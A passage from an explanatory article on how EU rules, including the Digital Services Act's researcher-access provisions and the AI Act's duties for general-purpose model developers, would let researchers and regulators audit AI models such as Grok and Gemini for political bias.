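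A researcher could ask a company for internal data about an assistant if it is built into a service that the Commission has already designated. These services include X, whose use of Grok the Commission began investigating in January 2026, and Google Search, which displays AI-written answers above its results. The researcher probably couldn't request data about the separate Grok and Gemini apps.

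Grok's replies on X are also public posts, so the right to public data should cover them, while it doesn't cover private conversations with ChatGPT. This makes Grok on X unusually easy to study, at least in law. But in December 2025 the Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. X's terms had barred eligible researchers from scraping the site, the same kind of ban that stops auditors from running scripts in most chatbots.

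The AI Act has covered developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, although they have until August 2027 to bring models already on sale at that time into compliance. Their public training summaries must name the largest websites they collected text from, normally the top 10 percent by volume. An auditor could check which newspapers and campaign groups are on that list, but it wouldn't show how much the model learned from each site or what the raters rewarded afterwards.

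The more detailed confidential documentation must describe the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the developer designed the model to optimise for, and how it checked its data for bias. This is close to what the FTC says consumers deserve to know, but developers give it to regulators. Researchers can't use their right of access under Article 40 to obtain it, because that article is part of a different law.

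The Commission can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access through an API or to the source code. It can use this power when the documents don't show whether a developer is complying, or to investigate serious risks from the most capable models. Those risks can include harm to democratic processes, but the code of practice that many developers have signed concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. An assistant that slightly favors one party would be unlikely to trigger an investigation. The Act classes systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk and sets stricter duties for them, but developers don't sell general assistants for that purpose, even though some users ask them whom to vote for.
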